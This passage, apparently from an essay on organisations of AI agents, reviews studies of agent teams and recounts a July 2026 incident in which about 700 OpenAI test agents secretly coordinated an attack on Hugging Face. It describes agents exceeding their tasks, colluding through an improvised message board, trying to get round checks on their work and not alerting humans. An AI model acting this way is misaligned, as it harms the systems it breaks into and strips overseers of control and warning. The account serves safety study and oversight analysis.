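Results for other models varied. Sonnet 4 teams scored much lower on ethics than single agents when the researchers told the agents to ignore ethics, but teams and single agents did about equally well in business on the ordinary tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both scored poorly on ethics. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send e-mails in the right format, so single agents usually did better in business than teams. When the researchers graded GPT proposals by OpenAI's published specification, they found a difference between single agents and teams in only some scenarios, including the bank loans.

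The experiments therefore show that a team can behave worse than the model it is built from, but not that teams usually do. The tasks were also designed to make profit and ethics conflict. In ordinary work, where the two conflict less often, the average gap between a team and a single model might be much smaller.

### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents under a central coordinator, agents coordinating among themselves, and a mixture of the last two. Tools, instructions and computing power were kept comparable, so a team couldn't do better simply by using more of them.

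More capable models did better under every arrangement. But how much a team helped depended on how well its way of coordinating suited the structure of the task, and a poor match made performance worse. This resembles Arbital's contrast between designing an airliner and playing Go. Ten agents can easily check the prices of ten flour suppliers at once, but they may get in each other's way on a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

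Larger teams also use more *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) counted tokens for teams that build web applications, and found that the number per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and rose after that. If each agent used 1 million tokens in a team of eight and 1.5 million in a team of sixteen, doubling the team would triple the total, from 8 million to 24 million.

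The figure of eight agents applies to one kind of work and measures how much text the agents process, not how good the applications are, so it doesn't set a natural limit on team size. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing the costs and benefits of designs that differ by a single agent, much as Coase did for single transactions in a firm. A company may reasonably pay for a ninth agent, or hundreds more, if the work is valuable enough.

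### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and not meant them to communicate, but many found a way to exchange messages and took part in the attack together.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents were instances of one internal research model and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

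OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Participation was much higher among agents present at the time. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

Most instances did not join, but there is little sign that they knew about the attack and chose to stay out. OpenAI stated in its technical report of August 2026 that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

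The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, including questions, ideas, results and offers of help. Some took on the job of assigning work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Another agent, running short of time, passed its notes to a newer one with the same task. Wijk and colleagues saw hardly any agents try to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

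Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the rest. One promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It seems to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. This resembles Shulman's superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. But the agent that had first suggested one of these experiments later cancelled its own attempt, because the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its task.

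A common interest can explain much of the cooperation without assuming any deeper loyalty. The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. Ninety-seven hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their tasks, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. An agent could give more than one reason, and the investigators did not check the classifications carefully.

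### Coordination and objections

The agents did not coordinate smoothly. They duplicated work, and one complained that somebody had overwritten its files after it had asked everyone to wait. Another announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. An agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. These agents communicated in short written messages, so their mistakes do not test Patel's prediction that AI firms will avoid misunderstanding by exchanging a model's internal representations.

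The agents also spent days trying to get round a check on their work that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using. Hundreds of instances exchanged tens of thousands of messages without correcting the belief that the check was in use, which fits the worry that copies are poor at catching each other's mistakes.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found one that refused to take part and another that continued but decided not to interfere with Hugging Face's running machines. An agent that wanted to e-mail a researcher for access to data first asked the others for permission. One of them vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. Objections could work when an agent asked the others first, but they seldom changed what the agents did. One agent decided to continue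 because the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it".

No agent alerted a human, though the investigators found between three and six that considered it. Some dismissed the idea because reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

Instances of a model do not necessarily form one agent on their own. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. It also found that some models had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training, which then reinforced the habit. Copies of a model with different training might have ignored each other's messages. In the consulting experiments, agents with identical weights and the same client excluded each other from the conversation.

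The investigators had six working days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They caught the model making errors and warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. A large group of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down, so nobody knows whether their cooperation would have lasted for weeks.

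### Compared with human organisations

The agents with narrow jobs in the consulting teams carried on after others warned them, as DuPont's business executives and the Soviet whaling ministry did. Shen and colleagues compare this with *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group assumes that somebody else will deal with a problem.

But people at DuPont stayed silent partly because they had salaries to protect and families to support, and the agents had neither. Their behaviour suggests that an organisation can suppress a warning even when nobody in it is afraid. Dividing the work narrowly and letting people choose whom to write to may be enough. If so, protecting whistleblowers would solve only part of the problem, in firms as well as in teams of agents.

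Members' refusal to take part seems an even weaker restraint on a group of AI agents. A company that wanted 700 employees to join a crime would have to recruit them, and some would probably refuse or go to the police. Among the agents on the message board, participation rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within a day. This gives some support to the forum reader's view that an AI would not have the leaks that expose large human conspiracies.

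The agents tried to deceive automatic checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. The agents often wrote down their reasoning openly, and OpenAI kept the transcripts. Employers can rarely read a record of what their staff were thinking as they planned a crime, so transcripts like these could make groups of agents easier to supervise than groups of people, provided somebody reads them in time.

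OpenAI's staff did not connect the warning signs in time. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were using an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to similar activity and advised that the test could continue. When agents caused an outage a week later, the leaders handling the incident did not realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July and did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.
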